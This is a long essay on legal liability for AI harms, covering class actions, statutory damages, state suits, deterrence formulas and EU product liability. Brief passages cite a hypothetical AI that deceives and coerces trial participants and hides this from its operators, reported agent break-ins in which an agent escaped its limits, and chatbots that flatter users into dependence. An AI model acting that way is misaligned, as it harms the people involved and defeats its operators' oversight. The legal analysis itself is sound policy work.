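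Discrimination law offers a closer precedent for biased hiring software. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), eight firefighters in Washington, D.C., lost out on two promotions. A federal appeals court held that they should share the value of those promotions according to each firefighter's chance of promotion, instead of each collecting as if he had been promoted. That works when the number of lost jobs is known, but a software vendor's customers may have filled thousands of different jobs, each with its own applicants and salary.

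Israel's Supreme Court considered proportional liability in *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul* (2010), which Versa summarises in English. A hospital had negligently delayed a Caesarean section, and nobody could tell whether the delay or the premature birth had caused the child's disabilities. The trial court awarded 40 per cent of the damages, and an appeal panel reduced this to 20 per cent. After a rehearing, five of nine judges rejected partial damages for one-off cases like this.

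The leading opinion allowed an exception when a defendant repeatedly exposes a group to the same risk and the ordinary standard of proof would always err in the same direction. The brokerage's customers seem to qualify. The four dissenters favored a broader rule that would have helped individual victims too, but for the time being it would have covered only bodily injuries, which would have excluded the brokerage's customers. Two judges in the majority feared a steady expansion of liability that the public would pay for, and a third thought any change should come from the legislature.

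American federal courts have been less receptive. In the Second Circuit's *McLaughlin v. American Tobacco Co.* (2008), smokers accused tobacco companies of deceiving them into thinking that light cigarettes were healthier. Their lawyers planned to estimate what proportion of smokers the companies had deceived, multiply it by the average loss and collect the total. Individuals could then claim their shares, and any money left over would go toward benefiting smokers as a group.

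The federal appeals court that covers New York objected that the companies could have to pay far more than the harm they had caused and would lose their right to contest individual claims. It held that this would violate due process and the Rules Enabling Act, which stops procedural rules, including those on class actions, from changing substantive rights. The evidence was also poor. One expert concluded that 90.1 per cent of these smokers had chosen light cigarettes for their health, but his method mainly showed that people prefer a safer cigarette to a more dangerous one.

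The brokerage's chat records would support a much better estimate, which answers part of the objection. But the brokerage would still lose its chance to show that a particular customer had asked for the expensive fund. A later Supreme Court decision, from 2016, does not help the customers much. It let workers at a meat-processing plant use average times to prove their unpaid hours, because each worker could have relied on the same averages in his own case. A customer who sued the brokerage individually would lose, because the averages would show only a 20 per cent chance.

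*The Puzzle of Class Actions with Uninjured Members* (2014), co-written by someone who ran a law firm that brings class actions, argues that a class may include people who lost nothing, as long as the procedure does not change the parties' substantive rights. Paying the 4,000 customers would probably fail that test unless the underlying law entitled them to the money.

A legislature could change that law. Gifford (2006) criticises courts for letting people recover without proof of individual causation when no statute sets the limits. Workers' compensation does not require that proof either, but its statutes define who qualifies and how much they receive. A similar statute for AI could entitle everyone who received biased advice to compensation for a share of the total harm. In federal court, the brokerage would still argue that the 4,000 had no concrete injury, so the customers might do better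 in a state court.

### When no single book or person's data mattered

Suppose 10,000 authors have each written one little-read book, and a court finds that a developer unlawfully trained a model on all of them. The authors sue for unjust enrichment, a claim that can make a wrongdoer hand over its profit from the wrong. The developer proves that leaving out any one book would not have changed the model's quality or sales, but the authors prove that leaving out all 10,000 would have made the model too poor to sell.

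This is an aggregate wrong, because the developer's profit depended on the books together but not on any one of them. American law provides no claim for it, since a class action only gathers claims that its members already have. No profit is attributable to any single author, so combining the claims of 10,000 authors still yields nothing. The case also can't start, because the named plaintiff has no valid claim of her own.

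Courts have found ways to deal with the reverse situation. If several factories each release too little waste to kill the fish in a river, but together release enough, a court may hold all of them liable. In that case, however, a fish farmer can show that he lost fish. The authors have to rely on the developer's gain rather than a loss of their own, and no part of that gain depended on any one author.

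Authors with registered copyrights can avoid this problem by seeking statutory damages, which do not require proof that a book earned the developer anything. The problem matters more for unregistered works and personal data. One person's shopping history is worth almost nothing to a company, but ten million histories may let it predict who is pregnant or in debt. Unless a privacy statute sets an amount, each of those people will find it hard to show what the company owes them.

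A court could divide the profit equally, so that each of the 10,000 authors would receive $5,000 from a profit of $50 million. But if the model also needed the posts of 10,000 bloggers, the bloggers could claim the same $50 million, and the developer would owe it twice. The model also needed engineers and computer chips, which the developer has already paid for. A legislature could avoid double payment by setting the total amount owed in advance. Many European countries do something similar by charging a levy on devices that can copy music and books. The money goes to rights holders without anyone tracing each copy.

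### When everyone is a victim

Suppose someone uses an AI model to spread large amounts of fake local news online before an election. A candidate defamed by one of the stories can sue over the damage to her reputation, but federal courts would refuse to hear an ordinary voter's suit because her complaint is a "generalized grievance", one she shares with every other voter. A class action on behalf of all voters would not help, because the named plaintiff would still need an injury of her own.

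An increased risk of catastrophe is even harder to sue over. In a hypothetical example, releasing a model raises the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. If such a pandemic would cost the United States $1 trillion, the added risk has an expected cost of $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American. Nobody would sue over 30 cents, and federal courts do not award damages for risk alone.

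Even if victims wait to sue until the pandemic happens, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to be careful. If investigators cannot trace the pandemic's origin, each victim can show only a one in 11 chance that the model was responsible. If investigators trace it to the model, the developer will owe far more than it can pay.

Rosenberg (1996), in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, argued that courts should hear claims over imposed risks collectively, largely to deter companies from creating those risks. To do this with AI, a court would have to decide how much risk a model added. The yearly bill for the pandemic risk would be $10 million if the court accepted one expert's estimate of a one in 100,000 increase, but $1 billion if it accepted another's estimate of one in 1,000.

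Perhaps for these reasons, such disputes rarely appear in the federal courts. Yu and Hutson searched for judicial opinions and found none on the safety certification of AI and few on AI taking people's jobs.

### Fixed payments without proof of a bad outcome

A legislature can make it unlawful to use a certain kind of system on someone and set the damages, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove what would have happened otherwise. *Baker v. CVS*, the case about video interviews and the Massachusetts ban on lie detector tests, is an example. Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job with the pharmacy chain in January 2021 and did not get it. He didn't have to show that the software was biased or was the reason he was rejected. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, he said he would have refused the interview if he had known it was a lie detector test.

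The law provides at least $500 per violation, according to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice*. The law also requires job applications to include notice of the ban. In February 2024 a federal judge let Baker sue over the missing notice, because without it Baker could not make an informed choice about the interview. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that the case settled that July. As a result, no court decided whether software that judges honesty from a video is a lie detector.

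Within two months, Baker's lawyers had filed two more proposed class actions against retailers over the missing notice, this time in state court. By May 2025, Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) was describing a growing wave of such suits. An employer that left out the notice can be sued even if it has never used AI or a lie detector. At $500 each, 100,000 applicants would be owed $50 million even if none of them lost anything. Legislators can limit this danger by capping total damages or by allowing fixed damages only for people on whom a company used the forbidden system.

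Fixed payments would suit the brokerage's customers, but they are less useful when the harm falls on everyone, because the legislature then has to choose who may sue. In 2024 California let anyone who received certain deceptive election deepfakes sue the people who spread them. A federal judge blocked most of that law within weeks because it restricted too much protected speech, including satire.

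### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. Officials can sue to stop the conduct without naming a victim. A private person can sue only if she suffers a different kind of harm from everyone else, as a fisherman does when an oil spill closes a bay. Courts can also act before a disaster. Nineteenth-century American judges could treat a large store of gunpowder in a town as a nuisance even though it had not exploded.

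State and local governments have brought nuisance claims against manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. They had to pay towards removing it from houses built before 1951, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove which company's paint was in which house. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a judgment of $465 million against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. The judges feared that manufacturers could otherwise become liable for almost any social problem connected with what they sell.

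The argument about control is weaker when a developer runs a model on its own servers, because it can change the model or switch it off, and stronger when the model is open-weight. Polluted information is a poor fit in either case, because courts have not traditionally recognised a public right to accurate news, and the First Amendment protects much false speech.

### Private suits on the government's behalf

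In a *qui tam* suit, a private person sues in the government's name for a share of the money recovered. The main American law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for federal money. The person suing does not need to have been injured, because she is suing over the government's loss, and she can keep up to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency after falsely certifying that it had run safety tests, an employee who knew could sue. But however dangerous the model was, the act would not apply if the developer sold it only to the public.

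The arrangement also faces a constitutional challenge. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), a Florida judge in 2024 became the first to strike it down, relying on doubts that three Supreme Court justices had expressed. On 1 September 2026 an appeals court reversed that decision in the *Zafirov* case, holding that people who bring these suits do not violate the constitutional rules on appointing federal officers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court left the lower court to decide whether the suits take away the president's powers. Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) predicts that the decision will delay a Supreme Court ruling. Even if the suits survive, the government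 can join one and ask the court to dismiss it, so they depend on political will more than a family's negligence claim does.

States can create similar suits without this problem, because the limits on federal executive power do not apply to them. California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets a worker sue, without class certification, for penalties that the state could have collected for breaches of labour law, including breaches against colleagues. Suppose scheduling software causes an employer to break a rule that carries a $100 penalty per worker for each pay period. For 1,000 workers and 26 pay periods, the penalties come to $2.6 million. Under a 2024 reform, 65 per cent goes to the state and the workers share the other 35 per cent, or $910,000.

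The same reform reduced penalties for employers that take reasonable steps to comply, after businesses complained that lawyers were using large potential penalties to force settlements. A worker must also have suffered each kind of violation she sues over, so PAGA still requires a victim, but only one. California once went further and let anyone, injured or not, sue over unfair business practices. One law firm used that right to demand settlements from large numbers of garages and restaurants over minor violations, and in 2004 voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property.

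### Suits by the state itself

A state can sometimes sue over a harm to a group by treating the total cost as its own loss. In 2000 British Columbia passed a law that let the province sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. The province can use population statistics and does not have to identify individual patients. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2005. A similar law for chatbots could let a state recover the cost of psychiatric care even if no patient could prove what had caused her illness. The state would still need reliable evidence that chatbots had raised the number of patients, and the patients would not automatically receive any of the money.

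State officials can also act before anyone is hurt if a statute, such as California's frontier-model law SB 53, gives them something to enforce. But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 1 per cent of the yearly expected cost in the pandemic example.

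## What lawsuits have delivered: payments, changed conduct and deterrence

A penalty deters a company only if it is large enough to make up for the times the company gets away with the wrong. If a wrong causes harm H and the company has to pay with probability p, the damages should be:

H / p

Suppose a flaw in a chatbot's design will injure 1,000 users, each of whom will lose $100,000, and the developer could prevent every injury by spending $30 million. The total harm is $100 million, so the developer ought to fix the flaw. But if only one in five injured users sues and wins, the developer will pay $20 million in compensation and save $10 million by not fixing it. To make the developer pay for the whole harm, courts would have to award each of the 200 successful plaintiffs $500,000 ($100,000 / 0.2). Compensation covers only the plaintiff's own loss, so the other $400,000 would have to come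 from punitive damages or from a statute that sets a higher sum.

### Why damages often fall short

Constitutional limits make the formula hard to apply. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so courts can rarely award the full amount the formula requires when p is below about 10 per cent. In 2007 it held, in a case against Philip Morris, that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The formula comes close to doing that, since the extra $400,000 represents the harm to four injured users who never sued.

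A court would also have to know p, which is very hard to estimate when a system is opaque. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 50,000 applicants and ten of them sue, the judge sees ten claims and has no list of the other applicants who were wrongly rejected.

Class actions raise p by including people who would never have sued alone, but many class members do not collect their money. In consumer class settlements that required people to file a claim, 9 per cent of those eligible did so in the median case, according to a 2019 Federal Trade Commission study. The average, weighted towards larger cases, was 4 per cent. If a settlement pays only the people who file claims, a low claim rate saves the company money. A deal with a nominal value of $1 billion and a 4 per cent claim rate would cost it $40 million. If claimants instead share a fixed sum, a low claim rate makes each payment bigger and saves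 the company nothing.

Insurance can weaken deterrence too, because a developer has less reason to prevent injuries that its insurer will pay for. An insurer can correct this by charging careless developers more. California and New York also forbid companies from insuring against punitive damages. The new policy wording that excludes generative AI makes rich developers bear their own losses, but it may leave the victims of a poor developer without compensation.

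A company also cannot pay more than it has. A start-up worth $50 million might have an AI agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the owners can lose only the value of the company, so their expected loss is $500,000. On average, they would save money by skipping a $1 million precaution that removed the danger completely.

### Harms too large for any company to pay for

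Even the richest developers, like a start-up, could not pay full damages for a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts make them pay earlier, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, hides this from its operators, and leaves 100 participants with injuries worth $100,000 each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which would be divided among the 100 injured participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

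OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal might be a real example of such an accident. OpenAI would ordinarily owe the agency little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, but under Weil's rule a court would also consider the harm that an agent escaping its limits in the same way might have done elsewhere.

Weil accepts that American law does not allow this at present. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to compensatory damages. In his example, they are 200 times the compensation. State courts and legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

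The size of the award would depend on a very uncertain estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the jury in Weil's example put that chance at 0.02 per cent, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk, and that jurors would at least have seen how the system failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation because it avoids such estimates. But a jury has to put a dollar figure on the risk, while a regulator deciding whether to require a $5 million safety test only has to conclude that the risk justifies the expense.

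Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk in place. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and would link the award to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. He admits his approach works badly if a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller accidents first.

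Awarding $20 million for a $100,000 injury would also give people a reason to get hurt or fake an injury. States can reduce that incentive by keeping part of the award. Oregon already takes 70 per cent of punitive damages, and the defendant still pays the full amount.

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They worry that strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, would hold back innovation. Weil argues that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. He adds that negligence law requires developers to take established precautions, while strict liability gives them a reason to invent better ones.

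Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A start-up that could not persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk could not release its agent. That would solve the problem of the $50 million company, but largely by making insurers or investors approve the model in advance, as a regulator would. Weil calls this arrangement a bit of a hybrid.

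### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas passed similar laws on biometric data in 2008 and 2009. Both require consent before a company records the geometry of someone's face. Illinois lets the people affected sue, but in Texas only the attorney general can. Both laws applied to a Facebook feature that recognised people in photographs and suggested their names, so they allow an unusually good comparison of private and public enforcement.

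Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015. Texas sued in February 2022, about three months after the company announced it was shutting down its face recognition system. The table also includes two private cases against Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photographs it found online and sells it mainly to the police.

| Case | Money | Required change | Time taken | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
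| Illinois class v. Facebook | $650 million | Face recognition off unless users opt in; stored face data deleted unless class members consent | Nearly six years | The class's lawyers, through the court |
| Texas v. Meta | $1.4 billion over five years | Notice to the state of plans that may fall under its biometric law | Two years and five months | The attorney general |
| Class action v. Clearview | A 23 per cent stake in the company | None | Just over five years | A settlement master, for the payment only |
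| ACLU v. Clearview | No damages | No access to the database for most private companies nationwide, or for Illinois agencies for five years | Two years | The plaintiffs, through the court |

Texas obtained more than twice as much money in less than half the time. One reason is that its law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, against a maximum of $5,000 in Illinois. But Texas first sued under the law 13 years after passing it, when it brought the case against Meta. During those years, Texans who objected to the feature had no way to enforce the law, while Illinois users fought Facebook over standing and class certification and won.

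Texas kept the $1.4 billion, while the Illinois settlement paid class members. About 1.6 million of the 6.9 million members filed claims, a high rate for a consumer case, and each claimant received roughly $400. Their lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 per cent of the fund. Facebook settled for about 9 per cent of the $6.9 billion that the whole class could have claimed at the statutory minimum of $1,000 each.

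When Facebook shut the system down, it cited public concern and unclear rules rather than the Illinois case, and a federal privacy order from 2019 had already restricted its use of face recognition. Better evidence of deterrence came in October 2024, when Meta announced a new trial of face recognition to catch advertisements that misused celebrities' faces. The trial excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea, as well as Illinois and Texas, the two American states where Meta had paid over its earlier use of face recognition. Since it had paid in both states, the exclusion does not show whether private or public enforcement worked better.

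Because Clearview could not afford to pay, the class accepted a 23 per cent share of the company's value, worth $51.75 million when the two sides made the deal. The members get their money if Clearview goes public or someone buys it, though the settlement master can instead demand 17 per cent of its revenue for a period. People who objected to Clearview's business will therefore benefit if it grows. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal, partly because it did nothing to restrict the company, but a federal judge approved it in March 2025.

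The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, asked for restrictions on Clearview instead of damages and got them in 2022. Clearview still sells searches of its image database to police outside Illinois. The database grew from about 3 billion images in 2020 to more than 50 billion by 2024.

### Social media and young users

Lawsuits over harm to young users allow a second comparison, because individuals and state governments have both sued Meta over many of the same features. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) describes thousands of pending suits by young people, school districts and public bodies against Meta and other social media companies.

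The jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* awarded the plaintiff $6 million in March 2026, half as compensation and half as punitive damages (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta had to pay 70 per cent (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). That share, $4.2 million, equals about 11 minutes of the company's revenue from the year before, which was $200 billion. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

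The verdict matters more as a guide to the other cases. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion. Since March, however, they have avoided another verdict in the private cases. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all settled the first school district's case before its trial, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, accused them of running away from a test case they had chosen themselves. The next two teenagers with trial dates in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims. Two more teenagers were due to go to trial against Meta and Snap in October. Meta settled with both by 30 October, one after jury selection began, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

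The states sued Meta in October 2023. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into their trial in California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion of this is guaranteed. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar obligations. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion.

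OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) notes that the guaranteed money is spread over ten years. That comes to $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 per cent of Meta's revenue. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) compares the full amount to a 1 per cent tax. But the states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, a threat that no individual plaintiff could make.

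The states also obtained changes to the apps, which the verdict for K.G.M. had not produced. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists a general limit of two hours a day for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram combined, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and stronger age checks. Most of the obligations last ten years. An independent auditor can inspect Meta's systems and data and will report to a committee of attorneys general. The courts can enforce the terms. Private parties cannot sue Meta for breaking the agreement, but they keep their own claims.

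Several experts doubt that the auditor will measure the right thing. In Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, argues that it should check whether teenagers sleep and concentrate better, instead of whether Meta has installed the promised tools. She also objects that the personalised feed stays on unless a teenager turns it off, which very few users do. An expert in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) says teenagers may also find ways round the limits, for example by opening a second account.

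It is hard to separate what the private and public suits achieved. The verdict for K.G.M. came five months before the states' deal, so Meta already knew that it could lose such a trial. Private plaintiffs also sued YouTube, TikTok and Snap, while this group of states had sued only Meta. But the restrictions came from the states' deal. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes critics who say that some of these restrictions might have been unconstitutional if a legislature had imposed them. Zweifel-Keegan calls the deal a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. Opponents of private lawsuits often complain that such suits make rules without a vote, and the same complaint applies here to elected attorneys general.

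New Mexico stayed out of the deal and sued Meta on its own over child safety and privacy. The privacy case arose from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected Facebook users' data for use in the 2016 election. A jury found 43.9 million violations of the state's consumer law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the penalties came to $219 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion in October.

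A private class action over the same scandal settled in 2022 for $725 million, or about $3 for each of some 250 million users. New Mexico's award comes to roughly $12,000 per resident. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal and that its shares rose 2 per cent after the announcement. Meta was due to publish its quarterly results that day, which may explain the rise. The formula could also explain it. If a $25 billion judgment has a one in ten chance of surviving an appeal, its expected cost to investors is only $2.5 billion.

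### The states' suits against OpenAI

The states have acted faster against chatbots, though families still sued first. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. Florida followed in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts.

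They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They point to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company gave its app, and to a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it did not keep. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action over children's data the day before.

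The states repeat much of what the families alleged, including that the chatbot flatters users and imitates human emotion to make them dependent, and that the company released one model after another without enough testing. Their legal theory comes more from the cases against Meta. A state that proves OpenAI misled its residents about safety can seek a penalty without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, which is the hardest thing for the families to prove.

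The states also raise issues that an injured user would have little reason to raise. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the company's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face.

These suits are too recent to have produced payments or court-ordered changes, but their timing may still affect other developers. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI companies will not have the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat children.

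### Product changes that followed a lawsuit

AI companies have changed their products soon after being sued, sometimes on the same day. When Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI became public in October 2024, the company announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline. A year later it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it did so in November 2025, before settling with the family.

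OpenAI published a plan for handling users in crisis on the day the Raines sued. Five weeks later it launched parental controls, which can alert parents if the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. The Raines had asked the court to order parental controls and alerts of this kind. They had also asked that ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods, but the launch did not include this.

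The match between the Raines' demands and the new controls suggests that the suit had some influence, but state and federal officials were also pressing for changes at the time. The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected young users of companion chatbots. Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban, and the company cited regulators' questions as one reason for it. Also, any change announced on the day of a lawsuit must have been in preparation before the suit was filed.

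The order of events sometimes rules out a lawsuit as the cause of a change in conduct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, after users complained and months before the first death case against it. In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in pictures after several governments had threatened or blocked it, and Ashley St. Clair sued xAI the following day. Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books before authors sued it over pirated ones, though the $1.5 billion settlement required it to destroy the pirated files.

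Lawsuits seem to have their clearest effect on when developers add safeguards. Character.AI and OpenAI could have added a helpline notice or parental controls at launch, but each did so only after a family had made a child's death public. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the pressure came from possible damages and how much from the publicity. The publicity depended partly on the suits, because the complaints showed the public what the chatbots had written.

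### The case against private enforcement

Philip Goldberg and Josh Hansen, lawyers at a firm that defends companies, oppose new rights to sue over AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. They argue that lawyers working for profit look for technical violations that are widespread and easy to prove, whether or not anyone was hurt.

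Their main example is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which lets people claim up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text. They cite figures showing 2,788 suits in 2024, 67 per cent more than the year before. They also describe a woman who filed more than 600 disability suits in five years over the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay.

They argue that government investigators can use judgement and let a developer fix a problem, instead of fining it, if the developer was not to blame for what a user did with its model. They also think people with real injuries can already sue under existing law.

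Their argument therefore applies to statutes that let people collect fixed sums without proving loss, such as those on biometric data or lie detectors, and not to the claims of the families suing OpenAI. Some of those statutes have produced absurd figures. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the hamburger chain White Castle had broken the state's biometric law every time an employee scanned a finger, which the company said could cost it $17 billion for 9,500 workers. Legislators responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one payment, which would cut the maximum for that many workers to $47.5 million. A legislature can reduce an excessive penalty in this way and still let people sue.

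The number of telephone suits is weak evidence of abusive litigation, since it would also rise if companies made more illegal calls. Goldberg and Hansen also write that the Supreme Court ordered *Spokeo* dismissed, but the case continued.

Public enforcement has some of the same faults. New Mexico multiplied a penalty by 43.9 million violations, much as class action lawyers do, and did not have to prove what any user had lost. Texas left its biometric law unused for 13 years. Officials can choose not to sue, which protects guilty developers as well as blameless ones.

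Critics have a stronger case about lawyers' incentives, though fees are not always the problem. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor, studied the class settlements that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007 and found that lawyers received about 15 per cent of the money overall and about a quarter in a typical case. The greater danger is that lawyers will settle for too little.

Lawyers for a class can gain by settling even when their clients would do better on average if the case continued. Suppose a company offers a class $100 million, and the lawyers receive a quarter of whatever the class recovers. If the lawyers refuse the offer, they will have to spend another $15 million for a 50 per cent chance of winning $300 million. Settling gives them $25 million, while refusing gives them an average of $37.5 million minus the $15 million, or $22.5 million. The class would receive $75 million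 from the settlement, but an average of $112.5 million if the case continued.

Judges are supposed to prevent this, because a class settlement needs their approval. In the Illinois face recognition case, Judge James Donato refused to approve a $550 million offer, and Facebook added $100 million. Not every judge is so demanding, and a judge who hears only from the two sides may find it hard to know what a case is worth.

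Most settlements between a company and an adult plaintiff need no outside approval, and their terms usually stay secret. EconoTimes' *Snap Expected to Stand Alone in Los Angeles Teen Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that the terms of Meta's October settlement with K.D.B., an 18-year-old, were not disclosed. The families who settled with Character.AI did not disclose their terms either. Other injured users therefore cannot tell what such a claim is worth or whether the company promised to change anything.

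A grieving family may have good reasons to accept secrecy, since it avoids a trial and keeps their child's conversations private, but the secrecy harms other people. Florida has tried to limit this harm with a law that makes agreements unenforceable if they conceal a public hazard. It has no similar law for agreements that conceal how much a company paid. Settlements with states are public, although Meta's auditor will give the public only summaries of its findings.

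### The suit over slowing AI development

Critics can point to a recent private suit that could make AI less safe. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They want an injunction and three times their losses, the usual remedy in a private antitrust case.

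*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) summarises the complaint. Six days before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the pace of progress. Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The plaintiffs allege that representatives of the companies had been meeting regularly since July.

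These subscribers say that they pay the same price for models that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain of a price increase. They concede that the effect has not appeared in any product yet, because models take months to develop, and this seriously weakens their claim for damages. An injunction requires only a threatened injury, but the subscribers would still have to prove that there was an agreement, not just that several executives shared an opinion. The companies can also argue that calling publicly for new rules is political speech, which antitrust law does not forbid.

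Critics of private enforcement can fairly object that the subscribers do not have to consider whether a slower pace would protect everyone else, while an antitrust agency could decide to leave a safety agreement alone. But rivals that agree to compete less can also save a great deal of money, and they could use safety as an excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and claimed that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

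The first case conference in *Buist* is due on 23 December. In the meantime, any of the four companies can lawfully slow down on its own. If they want to slow down together, they can ask the Justice Department for a letter saying it does not intend to sue them, but such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs. Only Congress could give them complete protection from cases like this one.

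## Rules that would make such suits easier or harder to win

Legislators decide who can sue an AI developer, what a plaintiff has to prove, and what a court may presume when the plaintiff can't prove it. The European Union is about to change those rules in favour of injured people. In the United States, some bills would help plaintiffs and others would bar their claims.

### Software as a product in the European Union

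The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires each member state to pass laws making manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, however careful the manufacturer was. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The EU has had strict liability of this kind since 1985, but the new directive expressly counts software as a product. A European family would therefore not have to win the argument over whether software is a product, which the judge faced in *Garcia*.

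The directive's recitals, its introductory explanations, treat AI developers as manufacturers but add that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled, under the old directive, against a reader who had followed advice in an Austrian newspaper's health column. The column told her to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A developer could compare its chatbot's answers to that column. The user would reply that she is complaining about how the software behaves, and the judge in *Garcia* drew roughly that distinction.

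Suppose the patient whose AI-written summary left out her penicillin allergy had been treated in a German hospital that used a tool an American firm put on the European market in 2027. Under the directive, she could sue the firm and also its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If she couldn't identify a responsible company in the EU, she could ask the distributor to name one. The distributor would become liable if it failed to name either such a company or its own supplier within a month.

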